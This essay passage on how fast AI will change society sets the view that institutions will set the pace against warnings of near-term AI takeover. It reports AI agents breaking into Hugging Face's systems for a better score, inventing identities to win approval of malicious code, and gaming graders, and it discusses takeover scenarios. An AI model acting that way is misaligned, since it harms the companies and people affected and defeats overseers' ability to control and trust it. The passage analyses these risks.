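A weakness of this comparison is that a description in words a reader of 1993 knows leaves out anything those words cannot express, such as, perhaps, the details of a long AI-generated proof. But people have produced work of that kind too. A proof in Klainerman's field about the stability of black holes runs to well over two thousand pages. If daily life had become inconceivable, it would be hard to explain an ordinary day in 2026 to someone from 1993, but it is fairly easy.

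### Slow institutions or loss of control

People who agree that AI is advancing quickly draw different conclusions about what will follow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organizations than on those abilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and to make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

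They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. The results of 2026 fit this well, since a computer can check a proof but not whether a school has improved. Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, people might be able to attain any goal they could state and measure objectively. If progress is heading that way, much of what people want from politics, work and friendship would change last.

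The same month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Forbes Australia*, he argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said at the event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

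Much of the disagreement is about whether slow institutions offer any protection. A hospital can take ten years to adopt a new system, and until then the system has little effect there. But a machine that acts without permission can have effects before anyone adopts it. The attack on Hugging Face is a small example of what Christiano fears, because the agent broke into a real company's systems to get a better score. In another test, according to Axios, an Anthropic agent invented identities and tried to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code.

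Both incidents happened during tests with loosened restrictions, and the second did no known harm. Marcus argues that OpenAI's usual safeguards or a physical firewall would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents are good evidence that models will sometimes cheat and deceive to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that a model could take over the world by 2029, since it would have to keep control while people tried to stop it.

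Later events have weakened some of the more confident scepticism. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that the record contained no sign of self-accelerating improvement. A few months later, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before, although automation explains only part of this. El Louadi also noted that yearly gains on MMLU, the test of exam questions, had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending had risen almost fivefold. But a test scored out of 100 leaves little room for large gains once models get most answers right. He also observed that people had conceived every major new design. This has held up better, since OpenAI's researchers still reported in late 2026 that most of the central ideas were their own.

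Kapoor and colleagues could be right about hospitals and schools while Christiano is right about the danger, because everyday life could keep changing slowly until a takeover interrupted it. Three years without a takeover would not prove Christiano wrong, because a high risk is not a certainty. Neither view makes the future inconceivable, since people can describe both briefly and prepare for both, although they could say much less about an ordinary day after a takeover than about one in a world where institutions change slowly.
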